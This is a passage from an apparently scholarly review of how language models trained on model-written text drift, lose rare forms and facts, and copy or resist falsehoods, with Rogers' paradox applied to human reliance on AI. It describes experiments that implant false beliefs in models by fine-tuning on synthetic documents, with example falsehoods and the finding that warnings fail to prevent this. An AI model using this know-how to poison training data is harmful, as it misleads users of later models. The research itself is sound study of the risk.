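Guo and colleagues tested whether language models change text in the ways that iterated learning predicts. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and started with 50,000 passages of natural text. In every generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations. Restarting from the same model gave every learner the same prior, as the theorem requires. They ran ten generations and repeated each condition five times.

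Rare grammatical constructions disappeared first. By the tenth generation, LLaMA-2's output had kept 32 percent of the original variety in the rarest quarter of 50 construction types and 88 percent in the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Drift also removes rare forms first, so the loss of rare constructions alone is weak evidence of the learner's biases. The order in which constructions vanished is better evidence, although it also followed their frequency to some extent.

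The proportion of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, with similar trends in German and Turkish. Rare irregular forms disappeared early, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten. The sampling settings may have contributed, because a temperature of 0.8 and the exclusion of the least likely tokens both favour common forms before any learning takes place.

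Guo and colleagues' most distinctive prediction was that compositionality would rise and then fall during self-training. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) defines compositionality as building the meaning of an expression from the meanings of its parts. In experiments with people, having to learn a language from few examples encouraged this structure. Guo and colleagues expected the rise and fall because self-training keeps that pressure but lacks the need to communicate. They measured how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another should have the same form.

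They also compared two filters. One kept a random 70 percent of the passages. The other kept the best 70 percent according to a larger model, which judged whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether it contradicted itself and whether it survived summarising. The table gives LLaMA-2's scores:

| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
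| Natural text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Natural text, random filter | 0.41 | – | 0.33 |
| Natural text, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The unfiltered lineages ended up close together despite their different starting points, as expected if both were approaching the same prior. Discarding text at random made almost no difference, while the quality filter preserved the structure. Verbs still became more regular with the quality filter, reaching 0.71, so it didn't completely remove the learner's bias. Ren and colleagues' result also doesn't predict the initial rise, since it describes biases that only grow.

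All these measurements concern linguistic form. Using "wringed" instead of "wrung" doesn't change whether a sentence is true. The quality filter tested whether a passage was clear and consistent, so a clear, consistent falsehood would pass. The experiment supports the idea that models pull text towards their own preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences include false claims.

### Fluent text and wrong answers

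In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text in which 25, 50 or 100 percent of the passages were synthetic. After each round, they tested its factual answers with 100 questions on each of five subjects, including history, geography and religion.

They describe three stages. The model first answers reliably, then gives wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence, and finally its output breaks down. One question was why the Spanish came to the Americas, and the correct option was to expand Spanish territory. With 25 percent synthetic text, the model still chose that option in generation 4, but by generation 6 it chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.94. With 50 percent, it had already switched by generation 4. With entirely synthetic text, its answers turned into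 repetitive nonsense.

Both mixed lineages ended up with the same wrong answer, which resembles a familiar story about other settlers in America. This shared answer looks like an attractor, though one question can't establish that. The result also doesn't show that a false claim spread from model to model, because Keisha and colleagues tracked the model's answers, not false statements about Spain in its training text. The model may simply have lost the fact, as with the invented people in Le's experiment.

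Another of their experiments fits that explanation. When they replaced the general Wikipedia text with passages about world religions, accuracy on questions about religion fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84. Text about religion apparently kept the relevant facts in use, even though a model had written part of it.

The evidence is thin, however. The study used one small model, and its example for entirely synthetic text is already wrong at generation 0, when every lineage should still have the same unmodified model. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that fluency outlasts accuracy, but training on contaminated text did not reduce accuracy in their own small experiment. They tested only one round of training, so they would have missed a decline that takes several generations.

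## Whether training favours true statements over false ones

Next-token training has no separate term for truth, but it could still favour true statements if they are easier to learn. Training would then act as a content bias, and the covariance between truth and copying success would tend to be positive even if nobody checked the facts. The main reason to expect this comes from data compression theory.

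### The compression argument

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because a likely continuation needs only a short code. An outcome with probability *p* takes log₂(1/p) bits, so training a model to predict the next token amounts to shortening the code for its training text. The minimum description length principle adds the cost of describing the model itself and prefers whichever model M makes the total for the data D smallest:

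L(M) + L(D | M)

Suppose a text contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly. Ordinary multiplication is a single rule that produces all the correct answers. If each wrong answer is picked at random from 16 possibilities, no rule produces them, and the model has to store 4 bits for each one, or 4,000 bits in total. If the wrong answers all come from a single false rule, such as adding 1 to the product, the model needs only enough bits to state that rule, however many problems there are. A model with limited capacity should therefore learn correct answers more readily than random errors, but it has no such reason to prefer them to systematic errors.

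The argument implies that training favours statements that fit a pattern, and many true statements do not. A model that has learned that a country's largest city is usually its capital would predict Sydney for Australia, so it has to memorise Canberra. Birthdays follow no rule, and a true one takes as many bits to store as a false one. The true date has an advantage only if documents agree on it, because a model can store one entry for twenty documents that give the same date but needs twenty entries for twenty different mistakes.

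### Scattered errors and systematic errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the argument on models trained from scratch. The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In the random version, each wrong solution contains a random mistake, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent version, all wrong solutions to one type of problem contain the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

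For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, 12 on average in the random version, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all listed errors)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text, with no preference of its own, scores 50 percent.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share against all possible random errors | Correct share against only the random error in the text | Correct share against a coherent false rule (solutions of equal length) |
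|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution gained about nine points against random errors, and a second corpus with a different generator gave almost the same figure, 59.4 percent. Against a coherent false rule, the correct solution gained nothing at any model size. The smallest models scored low because they spread probability over solutions that never appeared in their training text, not because they favoured errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave only 64 percent of its probability to the correct answers even though its training text contained no errors.

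When the errors were coherent, frequency decided the outcome. The smallest model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72 percent of cases when 60 percent of the text followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of cases when 80 percent did. Random errors did less well, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36 percent of the probability, whereas a model with no preference would give it 20 percent. The other 64 percent was spread over at least four errors, so the correct solution was probably still the most common single answer.

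In the two-variant model of selection, a rise from 50 to 59 percent means one round of training multiplied the odds of the true answer by 1.44. At that rate, true answers would rise from 50 to about 90 percent in six generations. But Krestnikov ran only one round, with errors from a random generator. In a second round, the errors would come from the model itself, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

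### Why one-to-one comparisons mislead

Researchers usually test for a preference for true statements by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to the correct answer and 5 percent to each of ten wrong answers. The correct answer is ten times as likely as the wrong one in every comparison, yet the model would write a wrong answer half the time.

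In Krestnikov's experiment with random errors, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87.4 percent of such pairs. That is 37 percentage points above chance, about four times the advantage shown by counting all the errors. For smaller models, the pairwise test showed a strong preference, while the full count showed none.

When errors are split among different wrong answers, sampling at a low temperature can still favour the correct one. The model in the example would then always write the correct answer, because no single error is nearly as likely. When the 86-million-parameter models solved 500 problems by always choosing the most likely token, those trained with random errors got 53 percent right and those trained with coherent errors got 36 percent. The advantage comes from how the model samples, so it would disappear at a temperature that preserves the learned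 probabilities.

The same problem invalidated the evidence that compression was the cause. In one experiment, Krestnikov gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. By the compression argument, a model should find this harder to learn than a single false rule, because it must also store which rule applies to which problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, and this was the central evidence in the study's first version. But the correct solution's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. Its win rate rose because the probability of a false solution was now split between two rules.

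Another experiment lengthened a single false rule by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the rule added one of these numbers to each product. If rules that take more bits to describe are at a disadvantage, the correct share should have risen with the size of the table. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, respectively. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that preference depends on description length, and now treats compression as a motivation for the work and a possible interpretation of it.

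The figure of 55.6 percent is also an exception to the main result, because a table with one number is a consistent false rule and the correct solution still had an advantage over it. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. This rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation beyond that.

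### Errors that a model can predict

In larger models, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed how the training text chose among them. In the learnable version, each wrong product differed from the correct one by one of ten amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which. The table shows the correct answer's share on problems that the models had not seen:

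| How the text chose the error | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One rule for every problem | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| By one digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| By the sum of two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – | – |

When the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn, the balance shifted from about five points in favour of the truth to about seven points against it, but no single falsehood overtook the correct answer. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct answer held about 43 percent, the error that fit the pattern about a quarter, and the other listed errors about a third. False answers would dominate such a question only when counted together. The shift may also reflect greater uncertainty in the models' arithmetic rather than a stronger tendency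 towards the false pattern. Krestnikov could not separate the two explanations, partly because the random and learnable texts contained different problems.

These results come from formal mathematics and models much smaller than commercial ones. In a test closer to ordinary language, Krestnikov altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on equal parts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. Each paragraph had only one altered version, so splitting could not distort the result.

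Few real falsehoods are that thorough. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, for example, contradicts unaltered maps, timetables and hotel reviews. One of Krestnikov's side experiments suggests that such contradictions can lead a model to favour the truth. When the coherent errors came with checks linking them to other kinds of problem, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 71 percent of pairs, up from 47 percent. This result is weaker than the main findings because it rests on the pairwise measure alone.

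### False statements in the same document

Training might also reward a model for tracking truth if false statements tend to appear together. A model that detects one false sentence can better predict the text that follows, which is likely to contain more. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. The models first memorised the facts, and much later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones.

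In 2,913 articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence about misinformation, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and that may be accurate. "Truth" in the study's small models also means the most frequent answer, so the signal would favour a popular misconception as much as a fact.

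Even a reliable signal of truth doesn't make a model write fewer falsehoods, because the model uses it to predict that false statements are more likely to follow other false statements. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B two false sentences instead of two true ones, the probability it assigned to a correct answer in the next sentence fell by a factor of 4.6.

### Teaching a large model something false

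Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge and met the true and false versions together. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied a large model that already knew a great deal and then trained on the false version alone. For each falsehood, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They did this for 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility:

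- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- earlier events that could have happened, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

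To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

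The more plausible falsehoods mostly survived both kinds of test, but the egregious ones broke down easily. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Larger models adopted the falsehoods at least as readily as smaller ones.

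The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted well how firmly the model would learn the falsehood, accounting for roughly 60 percent of the differences between facts on most tests. Earlier training therefore protects a model from a new falsehood mainly on subjects it has learned well. It offers little protection on obscure subjects, where drift also does the most damage.

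Slocum and colleagues also found that removing inconsistencies from the documents and stating the claim more directly implanted it considerably more firmly, while making the documents look more realistic mattered much less. Implanting a claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Varying the documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts.

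A warning at the top of each document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, likewise found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make models treat it as true, and Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, describes the same effect for documents marked as fiction. Specific corrections helped more, but models still affirmed the false claims 39.9 percent of the time on average, according to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres, which the documents corrected by naming Noah Lyles as the real winner. An article that debunks a rumour may therefore help pass the rumour on to the next model.

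These experiments gave false claims unusually favourable conditions. The synthetic documents supported one claim, made up half of the training text, and had no competing documents that consistently stated the truth. Fine-tuning on a single topic can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Its apparent acceptance of the false fact may partly reflect that general confusion.

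Pretraining might also give plausibility less weight. A commenter in the online discussion of *Negation Neglect* noted that models firmly accept true events that seemed implausible before they happened. Enough consistent text can evidently make a model accept an unlikely truth, and it might do the same for an unlikely falsehood.

### Repetition and the reliability of sources

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text that mixed true and false versions of 52 simple facts, such as the cheetah being the fastest land animal. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when 10 percent of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent of the time when 50 percent were false, and over 55 percent of the time when 90 percent or more were false.

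A quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, so roughly 40 percent were still correct when the two versions were evenly split. Prior knowledge gave the truth a modest advantage, but heavy repetition overcame it. Answers often changed abruptly after staying stable for a long time, so a model that still answers correctly may be close to switching. However, the training text contained only these facts, and a falsehood in an ordinary corpus would have far more unrelated text around it.

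People also consider who makes a claim, which is the basis of prestige bias. The source seems to matter little in training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and models learned the falsehoods equally well in each case. They mention earlier work suggesting that models can learn to favour reliable-looking documents, so the result may not hold in every setting.

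Models favour some sources over others when claims in a prompt conflict, but repetition can override that preference. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, buildings and events. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. Naming two users above a single table did not have this effect, so the models were responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually failed to restore the original ranking, but fine-tuning reduced the effect by up to 79 percent.

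Other experiments with prompts also found that models make poor use of information about reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said that the answer's source was right 0 percent of the time. The effect of repetition may vary between models, though. A 2023 study found that an older OpenAI model rated repeated statements as truer, but *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) questions whether this finding applies to newer models.

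Prompts are only an indirect guide to training. Repetition has a more direct effect in training, because every copy adds to the frequencies that the model fits. Synthetic data could make this worse, because a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it in thousands of documents. The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that the next model will also apply the falsehood more widely if those documents are of many distinct kinds, not just paraphrases of one text.

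### Which falsehoods copy well

Language models most easily copy falsehoods that are often repeated, consistent across documents, and plausible given what the model has already learned. The mistaken belief that Sydney is Australia's capital fits this description, but an invented birthday that appears once or a rumour that contradicts basic science does not. Novelty may help false news spread on Twitter, but it would often be a disadvantage here because a model assigns low probability to surprising claims.

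True statements can have the same three properties, and they achieve consistency more easily, because false statements need a common source or a shared bias to form a consistent system. Training therefore clearly favours false statements only in special cases, such as when the truth is an exception to a familiar pattern or appears less often than the false alternative. Krestnikov's results suggest that a true and a false answer are copied about equally well when they are equally regular and equally common. Even a small bias elsewhere in the loop could then decide which answer prevails.

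## How true statements go out of date and who supplies new ones

A statement that has been true for years is usually common, consistent and plausible, so language models copy it readily. It keeps these advantages for some time after it stops being true. When a football club appoints a new coach, thousands of older documents still name the previous one, and a model that copies them perfectly will give the wrong name.

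Commercial models make such mistakes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on questions to which the accepted answer had changed. They were almost always right about changes from long ago, but on recent ones GPT-4o was right 76 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87 percent. The recent questions may also have been harder. Outdated text could also override what a model had learned. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly but gave up 74 of those answers after reading a single outdated document.

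### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) modelled this problem with an imaginary animal called the snerdwump, whose best behaviour depends on the state of its environment. Some snerdwumps learn what works by trial and error, but lose a fraction *c* of the benefit in doing so. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, the environment changes with probability *u*, and a change makes older information worthless on average.

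A snerdwump that finds out for itself gets 1 − c of the benefit, whatever the others do. If copying is free and a share *p* of the population copies, the average copier gets

(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The benefit copiers get falls as *p*, the share of the population that copies, rises, because copiers increasingly copy other copiers and their information gets older. Suppose that finding something out firsthand uses up 30 percent of the benefit of knowing it, and that existing information becomes wrong in 5 percent of generations. People who find out firsthand then get 70 percent of the benefit. A lone copier gets 95 percent on average, and copiers still get 90 percent when half the population copies, but they get only 49 percent when 95 percent of it does.

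Natural selection therefore favours copying until copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves, which happens here when 88 percent of the population copies. Everyone then gets 70 percent of the benefit, the same as if nobody copied. In this result, known as Rogers' paradox, copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning for oneself, but the population ends up no better off.

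The snerdwumps in Rogers's model don't prefer outdated behaviour, and it is no easier to copy than current behaviour. Rogers left out content bias and the copying of successful individuals, and suggested that these might help explain why human culture seems to do better than culture in the model.

Accuracy can also fall while the average payoff stays the same. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating the evolution of social learning, uses a version in which individuals who try to learn the correct behavior for themselves succeed only half the time and give up a fifth of the benefit of being right. The environment changes in a tenth of generations. Copiers then make up 83 percent of the population, and only a third of the population behaves correctly, compared with half when nobody copies. The average payoff is unchanged because copiers don't give up anything to learn for themselves.

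Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a way out. A critical social learner copies first and finds out for itself only if the copied behaviour doesn't work. With the tutorial's numbers, where everyone starts with a payoff of 1 and correct behaviour adds another 1, the long-run averages are:

| Population | Behaving correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
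| Everyone finds out for themselves | 50% | 1.30 |
| Some find out and 83% copy | 33% | 1.30 |
| Everyone copies critically | 91% | 1.87 |

Enquist and colleagues showed that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats finding out alone. It is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than finding out alone. But it requires learners to be able to tell when a copied behaviour has failed. An animal that eats the wrong food soon feels ill, whereas the patients who copied useless remedies could not easily tell that the remedies had failed.

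### Missing facts and outdated facts

Le applies the same reasoning to a lineage of language models. For each fact, φ is the probability that a generation's fresh text supplies the current value, σ is the fidelity with which synthetic text passes on what the previous model knew, and *u* is the probability that the fact changes. If the lineage has the current value of a share *q* of all facts, its share in the next generation is

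q′ = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

The lineage has a fact either because fresh text supplied it or because the previous model knew it, the copy preserved it and it is still true. The share settles at

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

If φ is 0.3 and σ is 0.9, the lineage ends up with the current value of 81 percent of facts when no facts change, and 69 percent when a tenth of them change in each generation. A second equation tracks outdated values, which persist until fresh text corrects them or copying loses them.

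| Fresh supply (φ) | Fidelity (σ) | Rate of change (u) | Current | Outdated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 36% | 64% | 0% |

If each round of copying loses a tenth of the facts, 81 percent of them remain current after two rounds. The same share remains current if copying loses nothing but a tenth of the facts change in the world each round. The other 19 percent are missing in the first case and false in the second.

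By these equations, outdated values outnumber current ones only if copying is very faithful and fresh text is scarce. Suppose a fact changes once in ten generations on average. With perfect copying, outdated values would outnumber current ones if fresh text supplied fewer than about 9 percent of facts per generation. If copying lost a tenth of facts each time, outdated values could never outnumber current ones, because they would be lost too. Fidelity, one of Dawkins's three properties, therefore helps outdated statements as well as current ones.

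Some facts change much more often than others. A country's capital hardly ever changes, while a football club may have a new coach every year. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) labelled 4,031 questions by how often their answers change, and had to distinguish questions whose answers change at a steady rate from those whose rate depends on circumstances. Le's chain, by contrast, uses a single steady rate.

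New text does not always make old text false. Le also trained lineages of trigram models on a window of sentences that moved through Darwin's and Melville's books, so the vocabulary kept changing. To retain 80 percent of the rare words that entirely fresh text would contain, a lineage needed about 30 percent fresh text if the window stood still and 45 percent if it moved to entirely new sentences each generation. The lineages lacked the new words, but the new text did not contradict what they had copied.

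### Two thousand people who move house

To study facts that become false, Le reused the 2,000 invented people and, between generations, moved each one to another of the 50 cities with probability *u*. The fresh text gave their current addresses. The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each corpus, and the 1,000 least prominent about once each.

As before, some lineages restarted from the pretrained model in every generation, while others inherited the previous model's weights, the adjustable values that training sets. The table gives the percentage of people for whom the models named the current city, followed by the percentage for whom they named a former one, averaged over generations 6 to 10:

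| Chance of moving per generation | 10% fresh, restarted | 10% fresh, inherited | 30% fresh, restarted | 30% fresh, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 / 0 | 36 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 65 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 / 2 | 29 / 5 | 20 / 2 | 55 / 5 |
| 0.1 | 8 / 4 | 24 / 9 | 18 / 3 | 50 / 8 |
| 0.2 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 15 | 15 / 5 | 40 / 14 |
| 0.4 | 4 / 10 | 9 / 20 | 12 / 8 | 28 / 21 |

Models trained only on fresh text named the current city for 52 to 55 percent of people at every rate of moving. The decline in the other lineages therefore came from relying on copies, not from the moves making addresses harder to learn.

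Inheriting weights helped most when nobody moved. With 30 percent fresh text, the inheriting models' lead in accuracy over models that didn't inherit weights shrank from 46 percentage points to about 17 at the highest rate of moving. The inheriting models remembered both old and current addresses, and gave two to four times as many outdated answers as the others.

Outdated answers outnumbered current ones only when 10 percent of the text was fresh and people had a 40 percent chance of moving. In that setting, 86 percent of the restarted models' answers and 71 percent of the inheriting models' answers named a city where the person had never lived. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such answers confabulation and distinguishes them from stale recall, in which a model gives an answer that was correct during its training. Only stale recall is evidence that a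 once-true statement has survived by copying.

Some of the apparently outdated answers are probably guesses. After eight generations with a 40 percent chance of moving in each, the average person has about three former cities, so a random guess among 50 cities will name one of them about 6 percent of the time. Guessing could explain about half of the outdated answers from the restarted models with 10 percent fresh text, and about a quarter of those from the inheriting models. It could also explain why models trained only on fresh text named a former city for up to 3 percent of people.

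Le estimated φ and σ for the restarted lineages from the runs in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the other runs without further adjustment. For people who appeared a few times per corpus, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for accuracy and 1.5 points for outdated answers. For people who appeared about once, the errors were 0.9 and 2.5 points. The predictions of accuracy are good, but those of outdated answers are less impressive because such answers made up only 1 to 10 percent of the total in these lineages. The chain did not work for the most prominent people, whose addresses the models hardly ever lost, or for lineages that inherited their weights.

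### People who ask instead of finding out

Le set the amount of fresh text in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, that amount depends on how many people still find things out for themselves, and a good model gives them a reason to stop. Le therefore adds people to the theory. Some find out every fact they need for themselves, at a cost *c*, and are always right. Others ask the current model, at almost no cost, and are right as often as it is. Everyone writes down what they believe, and the next model learns from this text and any that the current model writes directly.

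Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. People who find out get 1 − c, and people who ask get *a*, the model's accuracy. When *a* is higher than 1 − c, more people ask, less fresh text appears and the next model is less accurate. When *a* is lower, people go back to finding out and the next model improves. The system settles where both choices pay the same:

a = 1 − c

If finding out uses up 30 percent of a right answer's value, the model ends up right 70 percent of the time, and people are no better off than they were without it. In Le's simulation, people gain at first because the model learns from a population that still finds things out. The gain disappears as more people come to rely on the model.

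Some people must keep finding out what is true. If 5 percent of facts change per generation and copying is perfect, the formula gives the required share as 12 percent of people when people write all the text, and 31 percent when models write 60 percent of it directly. Even if no facts changed, some people would still have to do this to replace what imperfect copying loses.

On this account, a model gives more wrong answers than right ones only on questions where the effort of finding out is more than half the value of the answer. This assumes wrong answers are useless but harmless. If they do as much harm as right answers do good, as in Rogers' original model, accuracy settles at 1 − c/2, or 85 percent in the example. It also assumes people know how accurate the model is. If they overestimate its accuracy by ten percentage points, they keep asking until it is right only 60 percent of the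 time, rather than 70.

Le relaxes two other assumptions. When learning the facts takes some people more effort than others, accuracy depends on the person for whom asking and finding out for themselves are equally attractive. With that effort spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and models writing 30 percent of the text, accuracy settles at 81 percent, and the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.70. The strict paradox no longer holds, and the gains go to the people who would find it hardest to learn the facts themselves.

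The other change is to have the model always state the majority answer, as it might at a low temperature, instead of stating each answer as often as its training text does. The model then repeats an outdated answer until new statements outnumber the old ones. For accuracy to still settle at 70 percent, fresh text has to make up 32 percent of the corpus instead of 12 percent.

### When checking pays

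People could also ask the model, check its answer against the world and, if it is wrong, find out the right one for themselves. This is critical social learning, with the model in place of the previous generation. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, finding it out takes effort worth 0.3, and the model is right 70 percent of the time. People who check have to find out the answer in only 30 percent of cases, so they average 0.91 minus the effort of checking. People who find everything out get 0.70, so checking is better if it takes effort worth less than 0.21. In general, if finding out takes effort c and the model is right with probability 1 − c, checking has to take less than c(1 − c).

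Below that limit, checking replaces finding out from scratch, and the mixture of people who check and people who simply ask is stable. If more people check, the model becomes more accurate and checking becomes less worthwhile, so some stop. If fewer check, errors build up and checking becomes worthwhile again. When checking reduces a person's payoff by 0.05, the model's accuracy and the average payoff both settle at 0.93.

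That outcome requires a lot of checking. By Le's equations, 68 percent of people have to check if people write all the text, and 98 percent have to if models write 30 percent of it. On hard questions, checking must also cost much less than finding out. If finding out costs 0.8, checking must cost less than 0.16.

This part of Le's work is theory and simulation, and has not been tested by Le with trained language models or real users. An experiment by Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, gives some idea of how people behave. They had 4,800 people judge whether a picture contained more blue or more yellow dots, in simulated populations where the right answer switched every ten generations. Some participants saw only earlier participants' choices, but in two of the five conditions they could pay 15 percent of what a right answer earned to see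 the dots for themselves.

People did some critical social learning, and tended to do it when earlier participants disagreed. An outdated answer that everyone agrees on therefore gives people little reason to check. Participants did too little critical social learning to prevent a significant drop in performance after each switch, and many followed the majority, which made the drop worse.

### Other models of the same loop

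*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025; final version 2026) simulated a population that could learn from an AI system, a year before Le's work. Unlike Le's models, this AI system has no separate stream of model-written text to learn from, because it regularly updates to match the average person. The paradox remained, in that making the AI system easier or more reliable to learn from did not raise the population's long-run understanding of the world.

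Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Switching the AI system off whenever people could expect to do better alone reduced their reliance on it but did not improve the final result. The result did improve when people could see the system's answer, reject it and find out for themselves. This probably helped because people who reject a wrong answer bring in new information even while the system is good enough to use. Less frequent updates did little harm up to a point, which depended on how fast the world changed.

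They also considered AI systems that learn from the world directly, for example by running code or searching the web. These systems improved the population's understanding if their learning took few resources and usually succeeded, but could make it worse if they often reached wrong conclusions. Le's theory doesn't include such systems, so all new facts come from people.

In another simulation, each use of the AI system made a person 10 percent less likely to succeed at finding things out later. Even a population of critical learners then ended up worse off than without this loss of skill. When people could also learn from each other, though with more effort, they gradually abandoned the AI system and their understanding stayed high.

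Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, pairs of people produce something together, and each person can do the work, leave it undone or give it to AI. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but AI's output gets worse as more people use it. Baumann and colleagues prove that, for tasks people would do even without AI, everyone ends up worse off than before AI if the decline is steep enough that some people keep working by hand.

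One of their examples shows why. Human work takes 2 units of effort and AI work takes 1.5. Two people who both work by hand get 4.5 each, which leaves them 2.5 after subtracting effort. Once AI is available, half the population uses it, and the average falls to 2.25. Someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 because the product is worse, so they have no reason to switch back, but their partner loses 0.5 too. In Le's model, a wrong answer harms only the person who asked, so people there end up no worse off than before.

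Baumann and colleagues find, however, that introducing AI always helps with tasks nobody would do without it, such as routine transcription. They assume the decline in quality rather than deriving it from training, and their measure of quality does not distinguish false work from dull work. Their theorem therefore supports the worry that people will stop supplying new material, but not the forecast that falsehoods will replace it.

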